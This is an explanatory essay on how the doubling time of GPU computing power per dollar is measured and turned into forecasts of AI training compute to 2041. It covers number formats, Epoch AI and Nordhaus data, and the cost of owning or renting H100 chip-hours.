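# Computing power doubling times and the training compute available by the late 2030s

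## How a doubling time becomes a forecast of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Models with more training compute have generally performed better, so researchers who forecast AI progress often begin by forecasting compute. Regulators also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", and places extra duties on its provider (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

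A common way to estimate the compute available in the late 2030s is to start by assuming that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. Ajeya Cotra assumed 2.5 years in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines. According to the essay *Transformative AI and Compute*, her model multiplied three components: the price of an operation, the amount someone is willing to spend on a single training run, and the progress of algorithms, which lets a developer do more with each operation. Forecasting from the hardware doubling time alone therefore amounts to assuming that budgets stay flat.

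### Operations, speed and price

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores to a fixed number of digits. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres driven, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, like kilometres per hour. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so the reader has to infer the meaning from context. Some papers also use the petaflop-day, the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, rounds this to 10²⁰ FLOP.

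A chip's peak speed can be calculated from its design. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many developers have used for training, has 528 units for matrix arithmetic. Each unit completes 1,024 FLOP per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s, or close to 10¹⁵, according to the technical note *peak FLOPS*.

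That figure is for 16-bit numbers. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, while the H100's ordinary circuits, outside the matrix units, reach only 66.9 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Comparisons between chips or years mean little unless they use the same number format or correct for the difference.

Price-performance is the speed a buyer gets per dollar of purchase price, in inflation-adjusted FLOP/s per dollar. Analysts measure it in different ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic and 2024 dollars. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so halving the number of bits does not by itself raise a chip's score. For legal purposes, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every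 FLOP equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore roughly double its FLOP on the Commission's count while the chip's score on Epoch AI's measure stays the same.

The purchase price is also only part of the cost. Our World in Data leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and Epoch AI counts only the price of the accelerator, without the rest of the server. Developers ultimately care about FLOP per dollar, the number of training operations they get for each dollar spent on using chips. Calculating this from price-performance requires knowing how long the owner uses the chip, how much of its peak speed the training run achieves, and how much the chip costs to run.

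### Growth factors and doubling times

Suppose that a quantity multiplies by a factor g every year. After T years it has multiplied by g to the power T, and the doubling time is the value of T at which this equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

**T = ln 2 / ln g**

and, in the other direction, g = 2^(1/T). Two growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, serve as examples. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 1.49 is 0.399, so the doubling time is 1.7 years. The training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 1.609, and 0.693 / 1.609 is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Some authors give the same information in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the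 base-10 logarithm of g: 0.17 for performance per dollar and 0.7 for training compute.

The formula uses a constant growth rate, but actual growth rates often change, so a doubling time fitted to one period can be badly wrong for the next. For instance, the computing power that chip makers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge of orders, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

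### Two identities for training compute

Two equations connect these quantities. Both are true by definition, and they describe the same training run from different sides. The budget identity runs through money:

**training compute = budget × FLOP per dollar**

The hardware identity runs through machines:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It never reaches 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation for a model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time, and calculates a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

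We can check the hardware identity on a larger run by using an independent count of its compute. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues found that a more detailed calculation differed by only about 6 per cent. With 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the hardware identity gives a duration of 68 days, which fits the two to four months they report as usual for the most advanced models.

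The same run can illustrate the budget identity. Sixty-eight days on 16,384 chips is about 27 million chip-hours. At an assumed round price of $2 per H100-hour, the run costs $53 million and a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The hardware identity also shows where growth over many years can come from. A run at 40 per cent utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better use of its chips. Erben and colleagues cite the view that training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year, which would limit the gain from longer runs to a factor of three to six over present practice. Neither gain can be repeated, so nearly all of a large increase over 15 years must come from more chips or faster ones. The number of chips depends on the budget and on what manufacturers can supply.

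Each identity is a product, so yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. If compute rises fivefold a year, FLOP per dollar must rise by a factor of 5 / 3.5, or about 1.43, which means it doubles every 1.9 years. The two trends come from separate fits, so the quotient is rough, but it is close to the measured growth in chip performance per dollar. The quotient also implies that most of the recent growth in training compute has come from larger budgets, which the doubling time of hardware does not include.

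### What two to three years means by 2041

Over 15 years, a doubling time of T years produces 15 / T doublings. The range in the common assumption works out as follows.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Number of doublings in 15 years | Computing power per dollar after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41× | 7.5 | 181× |
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 6 | 64× |
| 3 years | 1.26× | 5 | 32× |

If FLOP per dollar follows the same path, the $53 million of the Llama illustration would buy 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2041 with a three-year doubling time and 6.9 × 10²⁷ with a two-year one, a difference of a factor of 5.7. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 5.7 in about 13 months, and by the full 181-fold gain of the two-year doubling time in a little over three years.

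The measured growth rate is uncertain enough to make the table's figures unreliable. Growth of 49 per cent a year would multiply computing power per dollar by about 400 over 15 years. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year, and over the same period the two ends compound to roughly 100-fold and 2,000-fold. The estimate is based on 12 quarters of chip sales, which is a short record for a 15-year projection.

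Extending the growth trend in training runs instead gives an impossible forecast. A fivefold increase every year until 2041 would multiply training compute by 30 billion. Hardware improving at 49 per cent a year would account for a factor of 400, and spending would have to supply nearly all of the remaining factor of about 77 million. The $53 million run would then cost about $4,000 trillion, many times what the world economy produces in a year. The trend must therefore slow before 2041, and a forecaster has to estimate when. Cotra handled this by having each of her three components grow exponentially at first and then level off.

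### Quantities that grow at other rates

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a circuit, but people often quote it as a law about computer speed, which causes much of the confusion about doubling times. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit to minimize the cost of each. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon lowers the cost per component until the rising share of faulty circuits cancels the saving. In 1965 that point was about 50 components. Moore observed that it had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, a short history by the Computer History Museum.

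Moore's law is therefore an observation about the number of transistors (the basic switching components) on a chip. It does not give a rate for speed or for speed per dollar. Even in the original article, Moore expected count and cost to change at different rates. By 1970, the cheapest circuit would hold about 1,000 components, a twentyfold rise, while the cost per component would fall only to a tenth.

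Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that people often simplify Moore's law to a doubling of computing performance every two years. This worked well enough for ordinary processors until about 2005, when, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, speed stopped keeping up with transistor counts. For AI, the simplification instead underestimates performance growth. GPUs devote their transistors to the many parallel multiplications that training requires, and this kind of design change can raise performance much faster than the transistor count rises.

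Performance per chip has also grown faster than performance per dollar. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016, but Epoch AI puts its price at about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so the gain per dollar is about 37-fold. Over some nine years, performance per chip therefore doubled about every 1.2 years and performance per dollar about every 1.7 years. Someone who used the 1.2-year doubling time to forecast performance per dollar would expect a gain of more than 6,000-fold after 15 years, while the 1.7-year doubling time implies about 400-fold.

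The table below lists six quantities. The rows cover different periods, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Why it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 2 years (Moore's 1975 rate) | It depends on manufacturing alone, whatever designers do with the transistors. |
| Peak speed per chip | about 1.2 years, 2016 to 2025 | Designers also specialise chips for AI arithmetic, and buyers accept dearer chips. |
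| Speed per dollar | 1.7 years since 2023 | Higher chip prices absorb part of the gain in speed. |
| World compute stock | no direct figure; new sales double every 9 months | Buyers spend more each year, on top of getting more per dollar, while old chips drop out. |
| Compute per training run | 5.2 months since 2020 | A developer can also give one run a larger share of the chips and train for longer. |
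| Price of using a finished model, at equal performance | halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months | Better algorithms let a cheaper model reach the same score, and sellers can cut their margins. |

The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in existence at one time. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which is the flow into the stock. If sales grew at a steady rate for many years, the stock would eventually grow at nearly the same rate, but it adjusts with a delay when sales change. The stock matters for a forecast to 2041 because no training run can use more chips than exist. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest runs' share of the computing power added each year would double annually, which can continue only until the share approaches the whole.

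Of the trends in the table, the price of using a finished model changes fastest but has the least bearing on training budgets. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled current and past prices for running models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. A user who pays a tenth of last year's price for the same answers may be using a smaller and better-designed model on much the same chips, so the lower price does not show that a dollar now buys ten times as many operations. They also point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to use, so bills at the frontier can rise even while the price of a fixed level of performance falls.

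## Measuring how much computing power a dollar buys

Published doubling times for the price-performance of GPUs range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Over 15 years, the shortest would multiply the speed a dollar buys by about 1,000 and the longest by about 11. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Researchers have to choose which chips to include, what price to use, which number format to measure speed in, how to correct for inflation, how to weight each chip, and what line to fit to the results.

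### How each choice moves the result

A sample might include every GPU on the market, only those AI researchers used, or only the best value at each date. Changes in the make-up of the sample over time can distort the measured trend. Suppose researchers trained their models on middling GPUs in 2012 and on the best available in 2022. The price-performance of GPUs used in AI would then have risen faster than that of GPUs in general, even if no manufacturer had improved its products any faster.

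Analysts also use different prices. Some use a card's launch price, and others estimate what large buyers paid. For one of its charts, Epoch AI divided the price of an Nvidia DGX server, which holds eight GPUs, by eight, so that each chip's price included its share of the networking and other parts. An error that multiplies every price by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The doubling time changes only if that factor changes over the years, for instance because the rest of the server takes up a rising share of the cost.

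The number format often makes the largest difference. In a 2019 analysis, Bergal found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.8 years for 16-bit "fused" operations, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. The 1.8-year figure may be unreliable, since it comes from only nine data points. Over 15 years, the slowest rate gives an 11-fold gain and the fastest a 320-fold gain. The format can also change which chip is the best buy. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but for 4-bit arithmetic Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value.

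Correcting for inflation raises the measured growth rate because older chips cost more when their prices are converted to today's dollars. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025, growth is 45 per cent a year in current dollars and 49 per cent in constant dollars, so the doubling time falls from 1.9 to 1.7 years. Our World in Data adjusts with the US consumer price index, which doesn't follow the price of AI equipment but does show what else the money could have bought. An index of computer prices would be a poor choice because it falls as computers improve, which would cancel part of the gain being measured. A forecaster has to state the training budget in the same kind of dollars as the price-performance.

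A study that plots one point per chip model gives a card that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that sold in the millions. Weighting models by sales instead gives the price-performance of the average dollar spent. That average lags behind the best chip available because older models keep selling. It can also rise without any new chip if buyers switch from an expensive supplier to a cheaper one.

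Most analysts then fit a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance, which assumes a constant growth rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* questions this assumption, arguing that over long enough spans every relevant measure of hardware performance appears to have improved faster than exponentially. In a short series, the choice of start and end dates is a bigger concern. New chips arrive in generations, so the fitted line is steep if the period happens to include one large step in price-performance and flat if it falls between two steps.

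### The long-run record

The longest series, in Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit is the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He rated early machines by the time they needed for an addition, those built between the Second World War and about 1975 by a formula that includes other features such as memory, and later ones by standard test programs.

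Errors could have built up along such a chain, so a colleague checked the result by running 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. In this direct test, the machine was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as manual calculation. The figure from the linked index was 4.1 × 10¹¹, which is very close for a comparison across so many orders of magnitude.

Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell slowly until about 1944, then by 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64 per cent a year after 1980. These are logarithmic rates, so the time in which the cost halves is 0.693 divided by the rate, which gives 1.9 years at 37 per cent and 1.1 years at 64 per cent. The rate varied much more between individual decades. His regression implies a halving time of 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985 and only 0.9 years from 1985 to 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the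 trend of the previous ten years would have underestimated the computing power a dollar bought in 1995 by a factor of almost 200.

The choice of test also affected the measured rate of improvement. Among 30 personal computers sold within the same 11 months, performance per dollar rose at 38 per cent a year on one set of office tasks and 24 per cent on another. The US government's price index for computers fell by 23 per cent a year relative to general prices between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's own index fell by 50 to 58 per cent, depending on the period. At those rates, the government's index halved every three years and Nordhaus's every 1.2 to 1.4 years.

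*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, compares four long series, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's. It reports that since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years (doubling every 1.5 years), and floating-point operations per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every 7.7 years (doubling every 2.3 years). The series on instructions agree, but two of them draw on the same older dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

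Computing power per dollar grew more slowly in the 2010s. Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the cheapest hardware would take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, or 3.0 to 4.8 years per doubling. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, though, and chips with fast 16-bit arithmetic were only beginning to appear at the time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and still found that the cost of computation had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, though still rapidly.

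### GPUs from 2006 to 2023

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI published an estimate based on a larger dataset of GPUs than earlier studies. They merged two existing lists, removed duplicates, and dropped cards from before 2006, whose figures they could not verify. This left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released up to 2021, each of which was one point in the regression. The table gives their results for the full dataset and its subsets, with the growth each doubling time would produce over 15 years.

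| GPUs included | Number of models | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit speed | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 68× |
| Used in machine learning, 32-bit speed | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 152× |
| Best value in each month, 32-bit speed | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 34× |
| Those with 16-bit figures, 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 92× |

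Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not take the 2.07-year doubling time for machine learning GPUs as evidence of faster technical progress. The older GPUs in that group offered middling value and the newest were among the best, so part of the trend probably reflects laboratories spending more to get better cards. The group is also small, and the interval around its estimate includes the figure for all GPUs. They concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years, the value Cotra had assumed two years earlier, described the period best, and that the data made anything below two or above three years implausible.

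Prices were missing for many GPUs, which could make the sample misleading if manufacturers publish prices mainly for certain kinds of card. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis of speed alone on 1,848 GPUs, with or without a known price, and found almost the same trend.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 (GPUs and other chips that speed up AI calculations) that developers had used in notable AI projects. For the 33 with usable price data, price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Epoch AI adjusted launch prices, where they existed, for inflation and spread them over two years of use. Google did not sell its own chips, so for these Epoch AI started from the rental price and subtracted an assumed 40 per cent profit margin.

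The two studies agree well, but their main results cover only the speed of 32-bit arithmetic on a chip's ordinary circuits. Developers now do most of their training with numbers of fewer bits on matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The estimate of 49 per cent a year comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. It covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter, the analysts add up the performance of all the chips sold and divide it by the money spent on them:

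**performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)**

TPP stands for "total processing performance", Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure of speed. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 16 bits gives a TPP of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At the chip's 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar bought 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second.

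By the same measure, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The next table shows this average, calculated from the quarterly data, and the share of spending that went to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
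|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by about 6 per cent a year. Buyers were mostly replacing older chips with the H100 and then buying more H100s, whose price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, also lowered the average. Price-performance then began to roughly double each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

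The 1.7-year doubling time is an average over one flat stretch and one steep one, and it is sensitive to the fitting method. A line through all 12 quarters gives growth of 49 per cent a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent, or a doubling time of about two years. Epoch AI calculated its 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent (doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years) by bootstrapping, which means drawing quarters at random from the data many times and refitting the line each time. The interval reflects the scatter between quarters, but not the uncertainty from having only one full change of generation in the data, since the next may be larger or smaller.

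The prices used for Google's and Amazon's chips also push the estimate up. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had no ordinary sale price in this period because they run mainly in their designers' own data centres. The analysts priced them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its high profit margin. Google's TPU v6e has 93 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed and a score of 5.88 in the quarterly data, which implies a price of only about $4,100. At four times that price, its score would have been about 1.5.

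The lower price is right for Google, because that is what the computing power costs it. For the market as a whole, using that price mixes chips priced at cost with chips at market prices, in proportions that change over time. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 had no sales in the 2023 data and made up about 5 per cent of spending at the end of 2025. Leaving out these two chips and refitting the line reduces growth to about 40 per cent a year, a doubling time of 2.1 years. This may lower the estimate too much, because the two chips could well be better value than Nvidia's even at market prices. On the other hand, Google's other TPUs remain in the data, priced at cost.

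Epoch AI lists several further limits. The series counts chips when they are sold, though some take months to enter service. Each chip except the H100 keeps a single price, so the series misses later discounts. Peak speed also does not measure memory or the connections between chips, which often limit real workloads. Up to 2023, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. The balance may have shifted more recently for some uses. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of new results from November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

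### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and GB300 of 2025 show how much the number format matters. Performance per dollar, measured in bit-operations, rose 37-fold between them (roughly 200 times the performance for 5.5 times the price).

Epoch AI's data on peak speeds allow the same comparison within each number format. The P100 reached 9.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.9 × 10¹³ with 16-bit numbers. Blackwell Ultra, the processor in the GB300, reaches 8 × 10¹³ with 32-bit numbers and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers.

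| Measure of speed | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | about 9× | 1.6× | about 14 years |
| 16-bit, fastest circuits | about 130× | 24× | 2.0 years |
| Bit-operations | about 200× | 37× | 1.7 years |

Almost all of the improvement came from matrix units, which the P100 did not have. Nvidia introduced them in the V100 in 2017 and has focused on them since, so the 32-bit speed of a chip's ordinary circuits is no longer a good measure of its value for AI.

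Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which means doubling every 1.1 years. Over nine years, this "Huang's law" would give a gain of about 330-fold. The 200-fold gain in bit-operations is fairly close to that, and the 130-fold gain in 16-bit speed is less close. But Huang's law describes performance per chip, and the price of a chip rose 5.5-fold, so the gain in bit-operations per dollar was only about a ninth of what the law predicts. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared the law with their 32-bit data on both ordinary and flagship GPUs and found that it greatly overstated the trend.

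In the table, the gain in bit-operations is 1.5 times the gain in 16-bit speed. On most chips the two measures would agree, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The gap is probably due to the GB300, which scores highly because it is unusually fast in a very short number format. Its listed 16-bit speed is the same as the older GB200's, but its score per dollar is 2.33 against the GB200's 1.76. Judged on 16-bit speed, the GB300 would score about 1.55, making it slightly worse value than the GB200 for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

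This matters for the sales-weighted trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. Scoring it on 16-bit speed and refitting the line gives growth of about 40 per cent a year. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 as well gives about 30 per cent a year, or a doubling time of 2.6 years. These recalculations are too rough to justify preferring 2.6 years to 1.7 on their own, but two reasonable changes move the estimate from below the common range of two to three years to the middle of it.

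### One-off gains from shorter numbers

Developers trained most models with 32-bit numbers until the mid-2010s. They then found that models learn nearly as well with less precise arithmetic, and chip designers built hardware for it. The 2023 hardware study compared each chip's speed in several formats with its own 32-bit speed. On average, 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units was about 8 times as fast, 8-bit arithmetic 13 times and 4-bit arithmetic 18 times. On the H100, 16-bit arithmetic was about 15 times as fast and 8-bit arithmetic about 30 times.

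An eightfold gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of ordinary progress at the 2.3-year doubling time of 32-bit speed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) similarly report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that shorter number formats provided a further gain of up to tenfold.

A one-time gain from switching formats can badly distort a forecast. Suppose that price-performance in a fixed format doubles every 2.5 years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years. If developers also switch once in that time to a format that is eight times as fast, the total gain is 128-fold, or seven doublings, and the measured doubling time is 1.4 years. Extending this rate for another 15 years gives a further gain of about 1,450-fold. Without a second switch, the gain would be 64-fold, so the forecast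 would be more than 20 times too high.

A comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* shows the effect on a smaller scale. The paper lists prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100 of 2022, and puts the H100's computation per dollar at 17 times the P100's. Dividing the H100's 16-bit speed by the P100's 32-bit speed, and then by the sixfold rise in price, gives about the same figure. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 is 52 times as fast and gives about 9 times as much computation per dollar, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.6 years to 2.1.

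Counting bit-operations solves only part of the problem. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 raises speed about 15-fold, and adjusting for bits removes only a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 7.5 comes from the matrix units and from a design that favours these formats. This specialisation is also partly a one-off gain, because designers can add matrix units to a chip only once, although they can make them larger and faster in later generations. The estimate for 2023 to 2025 is largely unaffected, because the chips that dominated sales in early 2023 already had matrix units.

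It is hard to tell how much of the growth would have happened without these changes. When Epoch AI announced its database of AI hardware, it put growth in raw operations per second at about 20 per cent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. The 20 per cent rate implies a doubling time of 3.8 years. Epoch AI's chart of 16-bit speeds shows growth of 36 per cent a year, a doubling time of 2.3 years. Both figures are for speed per chip, so rising prices would make the gain per dollar smaller.

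Further gains from shorter numbers are limited. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". A developer who still trains with 16-bit numbers could gain a factor of about two by moving to 8 bits and another two by moving to 4. Even these gains are uncertain, because training often requires more precision than running a finished model, and the models might not learn well enough with shorter numbers.

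### How well "two to three years" fits

The common range fits the evidence since 2006 quite well for speed in a fixed number format. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's estimates run from 2.07 to 2.95 years, and the 2023 study's figure is 2.1. Comparing the P100 with the GB300 at 16 bits gives 2.0 years. In an overview updated in November 2026, Epoch AI puts the doubling time across chip generations since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years and says that Blackwell continues the pattern. Its dashboard gives 1.7 years for the average dollar spent since 2023. The two figures measure different things, and the 2.5-year figure is more useful for a forecast to 2041 because it has the longer record.

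Data on complete machines provide a partly separate check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year while their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, which implies that performance grew about 2.7-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year and doubled in about two years. This result is sensitive to small errors. If performance grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the doubling time would be 2.5 years.

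The range fits less well outside these conditions. From 1945 to the early 2000s, progress was usually faster than a doubling every two years. From about 2011 to 2017, measured in 32-bit arithmetic, it was slower than a doubling every three years. Neither period closely matches present AI chips, but both show that the rate can stay outside the range for years. AI developers' total gain over the past decade, including the gains from shorter number formats and matrix units, was also faster than the range.

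The evidence favours the faster half of the range. Only the series for the best-value GPU in each month gives a doubling time close to three years, and it uses 32-bit speeds that leave out the matrix units. For computing power per dollar of purchase price in a fixed number format, a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years is a reasonable starting point, with 1.7 years as a plausible fast case and 3 years as a slow one. A forecaster who counts every operation equally, as the European Commission does, can then multiply the projected computing power per dollar by up to four, once, to account for the move from 16-bit to 4-bit training.

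## From the price of a chip to the cost of a training run

Developers pay for training in chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. To turn a chip's price into FLOP per dollar, a forecaster therefore has to work out what an hour costs:

**FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 / cost of a chip-hour**

At close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 completes about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds).

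The 35 per cent allows for breakdowns. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta reached 41 per cent with Llama 3.1 405B, but that figure excludes time when the cluster isn't working. In worked examples from a cost calculator by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a failure interrupts the cluster about every five hours, and the owner loses 13.5 per cent of the chip time to failures and idle spares. Reducing 41 per cent by that proportion gives about 35 per cent.

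### Owning and renting an H100

Patel and Nishball put the price of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000 in August 2025. With networking, storage and other items, a typical hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) paid $250,000 per server, or $31,250 per chip. The owner has to recover this money, with a return on it, before the chip wears out or becomes obsolete. If the chip works for n years and investors expect a yearly return r, the level payment that recovers the price is

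**yearly cost = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

With a working life of five years and a return of 10 per cent, the annual capital cost is 26.4 per cent of the price, or about $8,240. That is $0.94 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year, or $0.71 without any return on capital.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also use electricity. Patel and Nishball's figures for energy and cost per token imply a total of about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The remaining entries in the table are round numbers I assumed.

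| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Server, network and storage | $31,250 per chip, five years, 10% return | $0.94 |
| Building and cooling equipment | $10 million per megawatt, 15 years, 10% return | $0.27 |
| Electricity | 1.8 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.14 |
| Operating staff and repairs | 2% of the hardware price each year | $0.07 |
| Total | | $1.42 |

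At $1.42 an hour, a dollar buys 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Patel and Nishball also use $1.42, excluding any rental margin. Many of the entries are assumptions, so the exact match is luck, but it suggests the total is about right.

In March 2026, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $2.35 an hour. Dividing 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour by that price gives 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, about 40 per cent less than the owner gets. Part of the difference is the rental company's profit. The rest arises because the ownership calculation uses a server price from before the 2026 shortage.

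The next table changes one assumption at a time. Results are in units of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Assumption changed | Renting | Owning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Utilisation of 29% | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Utilisation of 54% | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Rent of $1.70 an hour | 7.4 | – |
| Working life of three years | – | 6.6 |
| Working life of six years | – | 9.7 |
| Return on capital of 5% | – | 10.2 |
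| Return on capital of 15% | – | 7.8 |
| Electricity at 16 cents | – | 8.1 |

Utilisation matters most. The 29 per cent case multiplies Meta's 41 per cent by the 71.6 per cent of chip time left after failures and spares in the calculator's worst example. The 54 per cent case comes from Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, in which improvements to Nvidia's software alone raised utilisation in 16-bit training on 128 H100s from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024. A developer using the same chips therefore got 57 per cent more training for the same money within a year, though such gains must stop well before utilisation reaches 100 per cent.

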